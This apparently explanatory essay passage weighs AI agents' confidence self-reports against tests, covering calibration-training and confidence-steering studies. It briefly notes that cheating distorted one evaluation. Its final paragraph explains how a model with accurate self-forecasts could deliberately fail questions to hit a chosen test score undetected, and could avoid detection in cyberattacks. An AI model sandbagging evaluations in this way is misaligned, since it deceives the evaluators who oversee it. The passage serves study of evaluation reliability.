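The best argument for self-reports is that tests have serious problems. They are expensive, and they become less informative as models improve. Anthropic didn't run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. OpenAI dropped two of its tests of resistance to malicious instructions for a similar reason. Cheating can also make a test's results unreliable, and AISI says it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent can also comment in seconds on any task, including one that has no test because nobody has tried it before.

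These are good reasons to want something besides tests, but they don't make self-reports more accurate. The engineer knows that a forecast of 90% has a ratio of 1.42 only because she had a test with enough failures in it. She doesn't know the ratio for a new kind of task. The forecast may still reflect how hard such work is for AI in general, but she could get that information from another model. She would usually learn more by letting the agent try the task on a copy of the system.

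A benchmark can stay useful for longer if developers can't see the test data. NIST began a program in July 2026 that tests models on hidden data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The program starts with models that handle images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so it won't yet help someone choose a coding agent.

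The argument is more convincing for refusals and admissions of doubt. They take almost no effort to collect, and in Kumar and colleagues' study of desktop tasks, all 20 of the stronger agent's refusals were correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to take them seriously. The researchers asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions, then asked them again with the option of not answering. The models tended to skip questions on which their confidence had been low, and confidence predicted skipping far better than the other factors the researchers tested, such as the question's wording.

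The researchers then changed one model's confidence. They compared its activations on questions where it was confident with those where it wasn't, and added the difference to its activations as it read new questions. The model declined to answer less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it. So when that model declines to answer, this partly reflects an internal signal of confidence.

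Stated confidence was a weaker signal than the probabilities the models gave to their answers. It helped predict when a model would decline to answer, but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined only 4% of the questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. Declined questions are easily obtained evidence, but a model that almost never declines provides little of it.

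Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to pass whenever their confidence was below a given level, and the models adjusted how often they passed. An engineer can give her agent a similar instruction, but she has to base the level on the agent's track record. In the 100-bug test, the agent never forecast less than 60%, so telling it to decline bugs below her true threshold of 35% would have no effect. If she told it to decline bugs below 75%, it would turn down those it had a 20% chance of fixing and accept those it had a 40% chance of fixing.

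### Whether training improves self-reports

A developer can train an agent to make better forecasts instead of correcting for inflated ones. Hathidara did this with a small Qwen model that carried out tasks in a simulated household. In each of 120 rounds, the agent attempted four tasks six times each. At every step, it stated its confidence that the attempt would succeed. It received a reward for succeeding and a larger reward for forecasts with lower Brier scores, so it did best by stating its true chance of success. Hathidara tried four variations on this reward and a control that rewarded the agent only for succeeding and for writing its confidence in the correct format. The table gives results on tasks the agent had not seen in training.

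| | Before training | Control | Trained for accurate confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |
| Calibration error, all steps | .42 | .43 | .05–.12 |
| AUROC, first step only | .56 | .57 | .64–.70 |
| AUROC, first three steps | .69 | .71 | .74–.79 |
| Success rate for the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |

Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning the base rate. Across all steps, the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, much closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. The engineer could have made that correction herself without any retraining.

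The better AUROC is a real gain in discrimination, and the control shows that practice with the format doesn't explain it. But the gain didn't help with choosing tasks when Hathidara picked the half with the highest average confidence over the first three steps. The agent succeeded at 36% of those tasks before training and 35% to 36% after it. The untrained agent could already tell easy tasks from hard ones after a step or two. Training mostly let it do so at the first step, which is useful to someone who wants to stop a hopeless attempt early.

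Before running the experiment, Hathidara chose a stricter criterion, whether early confidence got better at separating successful attempts from failed ones at the *same* task. None of the four variations met it. In a second environment, a set of text adventure games, one variation improved this same-task AUROC by .07 over the first three steps.

The test tasks were new to the agent but of the same kind as its training tasks. Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment, so the results don't show whether an agent trained on household tasks would make better forecasts about bugs. The gains from Blandfort and Pawar's training didn't transfer broadly.

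*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports wider transfer, but for a different skill. Its 12 models learned to produce random outputs with specified probabilities, such as rolls of a fair die. Training on some mathematical distributions improved the models' sampling from others they hadn't seen, including ones described in everyday language. Sampling doesn't require a model to know anything about its own abilities, so this result is weak evidence that honest forecasting would transfer in the same way.

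More accurate self-knowledge could also make some models more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict which steps will fail is more useful to an attacker. It would also be better at faking a particular test score. Suppose a model aims to get 45 of 100 questions right and predicts that it can answer 90, but can answer only 60 of those. If it tries on half of the 90 and deliberately fails the rest, it will get about 30 right. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot their targets by enough that evaluators could probably notice, but a model with accurate forecasts would score close to 45.
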